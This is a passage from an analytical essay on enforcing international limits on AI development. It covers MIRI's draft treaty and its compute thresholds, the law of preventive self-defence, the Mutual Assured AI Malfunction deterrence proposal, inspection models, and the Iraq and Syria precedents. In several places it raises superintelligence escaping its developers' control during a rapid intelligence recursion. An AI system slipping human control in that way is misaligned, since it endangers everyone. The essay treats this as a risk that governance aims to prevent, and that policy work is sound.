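That precedent applies better between the two powers than to Arland. If American and Chinese inspectors both conclude that Arland has cheated, other governments have fairly good reason to believe them, since the two rivals seldom have the same motive to lie. If the inspectors disagree, other governments have no neutral party to consult. Governments that abstained over Syria in 2011 objected that the IAEA had relied on other countries' intelligence, and they could make that objection far more often here. The change probably makes an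 agreement easier for the United States and China to accept, but it makes findings much less useful to everyone else.

### Whether the procedure is fast enough

An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, which means that it stores each number in sixteen binary digits. Suppose that chips run at half their peak speed, a little faster than in the Arland example. Sixteen of them then perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and reach 10²⁴ after 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or four years. Scher and colleagues give a figure of two years because they assume 8-bit precision, at which the chip works twice as fast. The same arithmetic gives the times for larger clusters:

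| Number of H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations, 16-bit | Time to 10²⁴ operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 234 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours |

Training a forbidden new model on 16 chips would take two years or more, and the chips would soon be out of date, so the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters works for new models. It is less effective for existing ones. The same chips would pass the 10²³ limit on further training in about five months at 16-bit precision, and in less than two and a half months at 8-bit precision. Nobody would have to declare the chips, though their memory would limit the size of the model they could train.

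Someone could also spread a large training run over many small clusters. Matching a site with 10,000 chips would take 625 clusters of sixteen chips and cost about $310 million in 2025 prices. This would be illegal, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are. It would also be slow and difficult with current methods, which is one reason the agreement bans research into distributed training.

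The deadlines in Article XI matter mainly for hidden sites, because declared sites are monitored continuously and a run there would need approval before it started. If Arland takes all five days to explain itself, the Council decides at once, and Arland then takes the full 24 hours to admit inspectors, they arrive six days after Belmar's complaint. The Council has no deadline, so the wait could be longer. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass the limit in 56 hours, before the explanation was due. At 8-bit precision, it could do so in 28 hours, before Arland had to acknowledge the complaint.

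Belmar could save time by immediately requesting a challenge inspection under Article X, which would cut the delay to a day plus however long the Council took to agree. That would still be too slow for a site with 100,000 chips, but such a site is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or more if a state took care to conceal them. A thousand chips would need between 12 and 23 days, so the six-day procedure could catch them in time if Belmar noticed the site early enough.

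It would not necessarily be a disaster if inspectors arrived after the limit had been exceeded. In six days, 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3 needed. A model of that size was no threat to humanity in 2025, and the limit was set partly to leave such a margin. If training methods were still those of 2025, Belmar could wait for the inspectors.

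The margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If this continued for four years, the same six-day run would achieve as much as about 2 × 10²⁶ operations at 2025 efficiency. The time limits therefore depend on the research ban, which is harder to verify than the limit on compute. Intelligence agencies would probably notice large research projects, but a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

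The authors chose deadlines of hours and days in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before using force. They allow five days for an explanation, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and suggest that even this may be too long. If a government believes that the training run will finish before inspectors arrive, it has a strong reason to call the situation an emergency and act alone. As training gets faster, governments will be able to make that argument more often, and the Council's procedure will restrain them less.

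### Why the authors put force in writing

Arms control agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly in their draft treaty because they regard deterrence as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and expect it to work better if every government knows what a violation may lead to. Some leaders might wrongly think a recklessly built superintelligence is worth having, and Scher and colleagues want states to be able to use force against them if diplomacy fails.

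Because the draft treaty explicitly permits the use of force, it can also attach conditions to it. If it did not mention force, a state that attacked a data centre would have no duty under the treaty to publish its reasons, say what would make it stop, or submit to a review. MIRI's summary presents the agreement as a way to avoid military conflict, because governments frightened of superintelligence may attack one another without inspections and a procedure for disputes.

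By contrast, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that deterrence may fail because too many powerful actors believe they can win the race to superintelligence. The coalition would then have to stop them. The essay compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler, which exist to defeat a threat. The two positions are compatible, since a state can deter some actors with threats and attack the rest. But if the essay is right, members will have to carry out strikes as well as threaten them, and the vague standard of evidence and the Council's vetoes will matter much more than if threats alone were enough.

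Openness also has a drawback. The promise not to retaliate makes the threat more credible because it makes a strike less risky for the attacker. It would also reduce the risk for an attacker with a bad case, at least until the Council completed its review. Scher and colleagues reply in part that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its own security requires. That is true, but a state that bombs a foreign data centre today has to consider how everyone else will respond, and Article XII removes some of that risk.

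### What the right of self-defence covers

The draft bases the right to use force on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves every state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter otherwise allows states to use force against one another only when the Security Council authorises it. A state that acts in self-defence must immediately report this to the Security Council, as Just Security notes. The MIRI draft calls for a public statement but not for a report to the Council.

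Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may use force before it is attacked. According to Middle East Eye, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions. Under the strictest, a state must wait until an attack has occurred. Under the middle position, anticipatory self-defence, it may strike first if an attack is imminent. Under the widest, preventive self-defence, it may strike at a more distant threat. Milanovic considers preventive self-defence unlawful under the UN Charter.

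The middle position has two versions. Weller (2026), in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force*, takes the narrower one, which requires that the other side has made its forces ready for an immediate attack and decided to launch it. Weller's example is Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967. The broader version doesn't require the attack to be about to happen. It depends on whether the attacker has the intent and the capability, and whether this is the last opportunity to prevent the attack.

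Neither the Security Council nor the International Court of Justice has clearly endorsed even the middle position, according to the ANU Reporter's *Why the US strikes on Iran are illegal*. Its defenders rely on older custom. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE traces the right to the *Caroline* incident of 1837 and argues that the Charter left it intact, but the right it defends still requires an imminent armed attack.

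Training an AI model does not fit easily into any of this. Arland's engineers may only want to sell a better chatbot, and if a superintelligence then escaped their control, no government would have decided to attack anyone. The presumption in Article II of the draft doesn't help, because it concerns an aim to create superintelligence, not an aim to attack another country. A government openly building superintelligence to dominate its rivals would be an easier case, though even then the attack might be years away.

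The "last window" version gives the draft its best legal argument. If nobody can control a superintelligence once it exists, the last chance to stop it comes before training ends, even if things look peaceful then. But Milanovic's test also requires intent, which would usually be missing. The low training limit further weakens the argument. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect danger, which is prudent as safety policy, but it means a state that bombed a site as soon as it passed 10²⁴ operations could hardly claim that its last chance had come.

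The law could change if enough states treat preventive force as legal. After Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, Völkerrechtsblog noted that the United States, Australia, Germany and France had expressed some support for Israel's claim of self-defence, and warned that preventive force might be becoming normal. But Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) still described preventive self-defence as a doctrine the Charter has never accommodated. As the law stands, most strikes under Article XII would probably be illegal unless something other than self-defence justified them.

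### Members, outsiders and states that leave

For members, that other justification might be consent. A government can invite foreign forces onto its territory, so perhaps it can also agree in a treaty that others may destroy its illegal data centres. It is doubtful whether that consent would still count if the government objected when the aircraft arrived. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under any other agreement, and a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart even by mutual consent. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, a group of UN human rights experts described the ban on starting a use of force as such a norm. The earlier MIRI text says its writers are "not well-versed in international law" and wanted experts to review it.

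States that never join are a harder case. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. If Arland stayed out, neither the training limits nor the promise not to retaliate would bind it. The other members would have agreed not to call Belmar's strike aggression, but Arland could still call it that and claim a right of self-defence against Belmar.

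Much of what the coalition would do to outsiders needs no consent from them. MIRI would have the coalition start by denying them AI chips and chipmaking machines, and by banning imports of their AI services. These measures govern what members sell and buy, so the Vienna Convention doesn't prevent them, though trade law might. The measures might also be enough in most cases. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all took part, hardly any other country could make the most advanced chips, and the chips other countries already had would gradually wear out. Force would then be a last resort against a government that already had a large stock of chips or had found a way to manage with few.

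A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment while the other members monitor the process. Members may still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons program after it left the NPT. They discuss stronger barriers to leaving, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but do not include them in the draft.

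The draft cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for writing the use of force into international law. But Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorize force, while the draft's Article XII lets each state decide separately to use it. A Security Council resolution would avoid most of the legal objections and could bind states that never joined the agreement, but to pass one, the United States and China would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Under Article XII, a state should normally appeal to the Security Council, among other steps, before it attacks, but it may attack whatever the Council decides.

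## How mutual sabotage is supposed to turn into shared inspection

Scher and colleagues start with a treaty that gives its members a right to use force, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect cooperation to grow out of the threat of force. They argue that the leading states can already disable one another's AI projects, that each would do so if a rival came close to superintelligence, and that this prospect holds all of them back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could have answered a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

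Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. In its simplest form, their scheme combines verification and enforcement. Each government spies on its rivals, decides for itself what the evidence means and carries out the sabotage. Inspection would come later, once states under threat wanted to show that their projects were harmless.

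### Why rivals would disable a project

If Arland tries to build a superintelligence, Belmar has two reasons to be afraid. Arland may lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Arland may also keep control and use it to invent weapons that Belmar cannot counter, perhaps including a defence against Belmar's nuclear missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call this second outcome a "strategic monopoly". Both outcomes threaten Belmar's survival, so it has reason to act even if Arland's intentions are peaceful.

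The danger would be greatest during an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think states could stop such a project. The largest data centres stand above ground, where nobody can now defend them against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still do damage. The possible responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to make clear in advance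 what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues are making a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of MAIM, commenting below the post, concedes this and distinguishes the prediction that states have the means and motive to cripple each other's projects from the recommendation that they keep those projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

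The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it decided against doing so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### The proposed path

Hendrycks and colleagues list four instruments that would make MAIM more stable. Two provide information and two stop a project, and states can use one of each kind alone:

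| | One state acting alone | States acting together |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding out what a project is doing** | Espionage | Shared verification |
| **Stopping the project** | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect deterrence to "mature into a system of international verification", although inspection would supplement espionage and sabotage, not replace them.

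In the Arland example, Belmar can see that Arland has built a very large data centre, but not whether the chips there are answering customers' questions or automating AI research. Belmar would warn that it will disable the site if it suspects a recursion. Arland would admit inspectors because it does not want to lose a valuable business to a mistake. If they reported that the site serves customers, Belmar would leave it alone. With inspectors in place, the two governments could agree on more exact limits, and Belmar could reserve its threats for violations of them. Eventually they might install off-switches that they control together, so that stopping a forbidden project no longer required a secret attack.

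Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. In their conclusion, states grow rich from AI, relations between them improve, and they then undertake a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" with agreed rules for sharing the benefits. The standoff would therefore end with the creation of superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent until somebody knows how to do it safely. Hendrycks and colleagues want the risk to be very low, and they cite as a model the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. But they say that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion on a large scale without risking disaster, so the supervisors would have little evidence for such a low figure.

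Some of these steps have much better support than others. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in detail that rivals have the motive and the means for sabotage, but they give only a paragraph to the claim that threats would win access for inspectors. The precedent they offer is the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. Governments signed that treaty in 1992, when relations between East and West were unusually good, without anyone having to threaten an attack.

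Hendrycks and colleagues look partly to AI inspectors, which they call speculative, to tell a dangerous project from ordinary computing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that inspection would make finer limits possible, and this seems right, since a state can hardly enforce a limit it cannot check. But it is an assumption that states would then agree on the limits and that relations between them would improve in the end. The paper's chapter on deterrence mentions joint off-switches but does not say who would hold them or what would happen if the holders disagreed.

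### What Belmar can see before the inspectors arrive

Belmar needs some idea of what Arland is doing before it can make a useful threat. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold expects governments to misjudge their rivals' progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Development takes place at many companies and sites, and a breakthrough might come before analysts could interpret the signs of it.

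A government might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or mistake preparations for a national cloud-computing service for a rush to build superintelligence. Missing a breakthrough could be fatal, so a nervous government will lean towards attacking. Its rival knows this and may attack first. Spying adds to the tension, because Arland can't tell whether a spy wants to check on its progress or steal its work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles. Two governments may therefore judge the balance of power differently and go to war, each expecting to win.

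Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for reducing them. This is a fair defence of MAIM against an unrestrained race, but it does not show that states can start moving towards inspection, because Belmar has to make its threat while it still depends on spies.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls the reasoning circular. Belmar threatens to act if Arland crosses a line. Without inspectors, Belmar can't tell whether Arland has crossed it, but it is relying on the threat to get inspectors in. Belmar could avoid this problem by threatening things it can see, such as all of Arland's large data centres, whether or not they are dangerous. The essay describes such threats as blackmail that states have reason to resist, and finds no precedent for them. They would also reverse the burden of proof, since Arland's data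 centres would be targets until Arland showed that they were harmless.

Threats against visible sites might also push the riskiest work into hidden ones. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this may not be true if a state takes care to hide them.

### Whether a recursion would leave time to respond

Hendrycks and colleagues give an intelligence recursion as the main example of something worth deterring. MIRI objects that a government that waits until AI systems can run a recursion is waiting until the last possible moment, and that some researchers expect the process to move too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean that the process would last days or weeks. They answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give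 rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

Even months might be too little time for shared institutions to act. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If recursion made the leader's research ten times faster while the follower's continued at the old pace, the gap would double to a year's worth of progress in 20 days. In seven weeks, the time the IAEA's quickest referral took to reach a vote, the leader would make about sixteen months of progress at the old pace. Saboteurs don't have to wait for a vote, so a fast recursion would favour unilateral instruments over shared ones.

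A recursion may also have no clear beginning. MIRI expects AI to speed up research gradually, so that no single increase would look like a good reason for an attack. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages were arguably already visible, because AI engineers relied so heavily on coding agents. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

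Vagueness may help to deter an attack, but it would make inspection much harder, because inspectors cannot make a finding without a rule to compare their evidence with. A recursion would be especially hard to inspect for. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they found it somewhat reassuring that existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to such research. There is less reason for reassurance now if Rendall and colleagues are right about coding agents.

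MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could check this more easily, and states would have more time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines with wider safety margins may be necessary, and expect inspection to make them enforceable, so they disagree with MIRI about recursion less than it first appears. But an early line would delay useful AI, as MIRI acknowledges, and MAIM's supporters hope to spare ordinary services.

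### Whether the threat would deter anyone

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM, points out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival sabotage it. The state may therefore see little to lose by going ahead.

Suppose success would be worth 100 units to Arland, the project costs 5 units, and Belmar has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. Trying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average, while giving up is worth nothing, so Arland should try. If Belmar also imposed a loss of 10 whenever it stopped the project, trying would be worth 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4, and Arland should give up. In this example, Belmar can deter Arland only by threatening to do more than stop the project. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the numbers, and warns that moving from stopping projects to punishing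 states would make escalation much more likely.

A 90 per cent success rate is also hard to achieve. The MIRI essay describes exercises its author took part in that simulated an AI race, in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he never saw it stop either of them. A few games are weak evidence about what real governments could do.

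Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. Protecting a project costs money that the rival could have spent on research. If other states tie their most severe threats to a recursion, the rival also has a reason to choose safer methods. And a state that fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk gives others good evidence of what it intends. These are stronger reasons to expect a slower and perhaps more careful project than to expect the rival to invite inspectors.

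The threat might also fail because Belmar is afraid to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they doubted that superintelligence would bring domination. Some experts share that doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear forces could be protected by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The United States could also reject MAIM altogether, protect and conceal its projects, and threaten massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on the rules.

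Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this criticism treats MAIM too much like nuclear deterrence. Belmar would act to stop a dangerous project before Belmar itself was attacked, so it would not need forces that could survive a first strike. The sabotage could also work without anyone knowing who was behind it. Anonymous sabotage may be enough to slow Arland's project, but not to obtain inspections. If Arland can't tell who sabotaged its training run, or whether the run simply failed, it does not know whose inspectors to admit. To use sabotage as leverage, Belmar would have to threaten it openly and risk the retaliation that secrecy helps it avoid.

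Another objection is political, because governments now regard training an AI as normal business and an attack on a data centre as an outrage. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for total dominance better deserves this description and could count as an act of war, and that opinion will change as officials understand the stakes. The law of self-defence would also have to change.

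### When a state would let its rival look

Even if Belmar's threat is credible and Arland knows what Belmar wants, Arland still has to decide whether inspection would make it safer. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is harmless makes a mistaken attack less likely. But the inspector may also learn which sites Arland depends on most and how well it protects them, which would help Belmar if it decided to attack.

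*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which one state might arm in secret and another monitors it and can respond with war or an arms build-up. A deal between them can work only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

The requirement to deter cheating can be written in simplified form, leaving out the lower value that the model gives to future gains:

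[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for keeping the deal. A state that cheats loses this reward if monitors detect the project or if the project succeeds, since success would be obvious. G is how much more the state would gain from success than from being punished, and k is the project's cost. The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

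With invented values of 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, the monitors need these chances of detection:

| Chance that a secret project succeeds in one period (λ) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 25% | 87% |

Faster AI research would raise λ, and the prospect of a strategic monopoly would make G enormous. So if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about superintelligence, monitors would need a very high chance of catching a cheat.

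This does not by itself rule out a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring gave away nothing of military value, the two states could always find a level of inspection that worked, however tempting it was to cheat. The trouble is that inspection usually does give something away. Their model has three possible outcomes:

- If Belmar's spies can see enough from outside, the states can make a deal without inspections.
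- If the spies can't see enough but inspection gives away little, they can make a deal with inspections.
- If the inspections that Belmar needs would expose Arland too much, there is no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted the inspections that wider limits would have required because it feared they would reveal its weaknesses. During the Cold War, most of the superpowers' agreements covered only weapons that each could monitor for itself.

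Their third case, Iraq, is the closest to a test of MAIM's central step. The United States imposed sanctions on Iraq, carried out limited strikes and encouraged rebellion, so Iraq had good reason to believe its threats. Iraq had also suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. By Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, a threatened government with nothing to hide should have welcomed inspectors. Iraq instead obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, the inspectors could never fully reassure other governments, which contributed to the American invasion of 2003.

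The Iraq case shows how a threat of attack can work against inspection. The more willing Belmar seems to attack, the more urgently Arland needs to prove its innocence, but the more dangerous it becomes to let Belmar inspect its facilities. The case is an imperfect guide to relations between the United States and China, because Iraq was a weak dictatorship facing a superpower and planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

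Large data centres may be among the easier sites to open to inspection. Satellites already show Belmar where the biggest ones are, so inspectors would add little to its list of targets. Belmar cannot see from outside what work the chips are doing, and an inspection that revealed only this might be safe enough to accept. Declaring a hidden site to inspectors, however, would remove its main protection.

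How intrusive inspections must be also depends on the rule being checked. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making it into bombs. A few large plants produce the material slowly, whereas a state could assemble bombs quickly at any of many military bases, so inspections for assembly would have to be much more intrusive. By the same reasoning, states should accept inspections for large training runs more readily than inspections for a recursion, which might take place in any big data centre alongside ordinary work.

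### A leader's reasons to refuse

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let monitors check them. One cluster may serve commercial customers, military programmes and intelligence agencies. Even a narrow series of records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's supply of computing power is, and a future AI might extract more from stored data than anyone can today.

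Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a state to release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, so its rival demands more access. Better analytical tools catch more cheating, but they also make the data more revealing. He proposes "filterability", which would let the inspected state check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. He considers it an open question whether this could work for AI against a powerful state.

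Governments that want inspection may still disagree about how much is enough. In early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

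A state that expects a permanent lead has even less reason to agree, since monitoring would mostly warn the state that is behind. Daley finds an agreement most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, fear that a lead in superintelligence could last indefinitely. Their scheme works only if the threat of sabotage convinces the leader that it will never get to use its lead. If the threat is credible, the leader has something to gain from inspection. Otherwise, the state that is behind will want inspections but have no way to get them.

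The leader could instead try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might show that its AI systems lacked the ability or the tendency to overpower other countries. It finds that the technology for verifying such a claim is still at an early stage. Verification would be particularly difficult if American developers wanted to keep their methods secret, as they probably would.

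### Fewer sites or sturdier ones

One extension of MAIM would put most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. The organisation could cut off access to the chips, and member states would keep their own means of stopping dangerous work, including attack as a last resort. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch. But the organisation would enforce the rules as well as verify compliance, and states would have to hand over control of their chips, a far larger concession than admitting inspectors.

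Other researchers would rather make sabotage less effective. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would deter conflict over AI by helping American AI development survive disruption. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, would have states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against nuclear missiles.

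Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that resilience would both help and hinder inspection. If Arland's AI industry could survive an attack, Arland could admit inspectors more safely, because their knowledge of its data centres would be less useful to an attacker. But Belmar's threats would also be less effective, so Arland would need some other reason to accept inspection, such as access to trade or a shared fear of losing control of AI.

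Rendall and colleagues put more weight on that shared fear. They recommend that the United States work on AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race. As of October 2026, they did not think China was yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American threat to sabotage Chinese projects might persuade China that it had to race.

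## Whether leaving the response to states makes enforcement arbitrary

Governments decide what happens to a violator under certification, MIRI's draft treaty, and deterrence by sabotage. Their enforcement would be arbitrary if it had little to do with what inspectors found. Governments might do nothing about a finding, for example if Arland broke the training limit and kept its chips even after inspectors reported it. Or they might act without a finding or against one, as Belmar would if it bombed a data centre that inspectors had cleared.

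### What detection is worth without a response

The American strategist Fred Iklé raised the problem in "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret explosion, which Iklé thought was only half the question. A government that expects inspectors to catch it may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*). His RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), had already set out much of the argument.

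In symbols, a state has reason not to cheat if

d × r × L > G

where d is the chance of detection, r is the chance that other states respond once they know, L is the loss their response inflicts, and G is what the state gains by cheating.

Suppose one inspectorate detects 90 per cent of violations, but governments respond to only 20 per cent of those. A violator then has a 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 chance of punishment. If a second inspectorate detects only half of violations but governments respond to 80 per cent of those, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the second arrangement deters more despite its weaker detection. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be more than about 5.6 times the gain in the first case and 2.5 times in the second. Perfect detection would raise the chance of punishment in the first case only to 0.20, whereas doubling the response rate would raise it to 0.36.

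The kind of response matters too. Iklé called some responses "restorative" because they only return the injured country to where it would have been without the agreement. In the formula, L is then no greater than G, so the condition can't hold even if detection and response are certain. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He expected more from punitive responses, above all a new arms build-up that left the violator worse off than before it cheated. Blandford argues in a law journal article that violators of security agreements have often suffered such losses, because rivals arm and form alliances against them even if no central authority tells them to.

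This kind of punishment is poorly suited to AI agreements. If Arland broke a limit on training compute, the equivalent of rearmament would be for the other states to drop the limit and race Arland to superintelligence, which is what the agreement was meant to prevent. They would need a different penalty, such as cutting trade with Arland.

Iklé was concerned with findings that bring no response, but punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as well. Let f be the chance that a state suffers the same loss even though it complies. Cheating then adds only the difference between the two risks, and the condition becomes

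(d × r − f) × L > G

A government has little reason to keep its promises if it expects to be attacked whatever it does. If the second inspectorate's members also attacked compliant states 25 per cent of the time, the difference would be 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.18 that the first inspectorate achieves if its members never punish compliant states.

### Iraq in 1998 and 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. On 31 October 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM. It backed down two weeks later, when American and British air strikes were imminent, but on 15 December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left Baghdad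 the next day. The United States and Britain began four days of bombing that night, while the Security Council was discussing Butler's report.

The bombing followed a finding, but the Council had not chosen that response. The United States and Britain said that earlier resolutions already authorized it, and Russia and China disagreed. Whatever its effect on Iraq's weapons factories, the bombing lost the UN its best source of information about them, because Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out for almost four years. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq, which gave the Iraqi government another reason to refuse inspections.

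In November 2002 the Council voted 15 to 0 to declare Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and give it a final opportunity to comply. Inspectors returned on 27 November. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, whose inspectors were looking for chemical and biological weapons, still had questions about old stocks that Iraq could not account for. But Iraq was by then destroying banned missiles, and Blix thought the remaining work would take months.

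The United States, Britain and Spain could not get a resolution authorising war with Iraq through the UN Security Council and gave up on 17 March 2003. The inspectors left the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March. American investigators later searched Iraq and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the clearest case of a response that went against the evidence inspectors had gathered. Their reports probably help explain why most of the Security Council would not support the war, but they did not prevent it. American officials could also cite the Council's own finding of material breach, made before the inspectors returned. An AI inspectorate could reduce the risk of states acting on outdated findings by putting an expiry date on each one.

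### Chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to attack, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Security Council decided in Resolution 2118 to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its promises. Two years later the Council set up a joint team from the UN and the OPCW to identify who was behind further attacks.

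| Attack | Military response | Inspectors confirm the use of chemicals | Inspectors name those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | None | 16 September 2013 | Outside their mandate |
| Three chlorine attacks, 2014–15 | None | 2014 and 2015 | August and October 2016: Syrian government forces |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | 7 April 2017 | 29 June 2017 | 26 October 2017: Syrian government |
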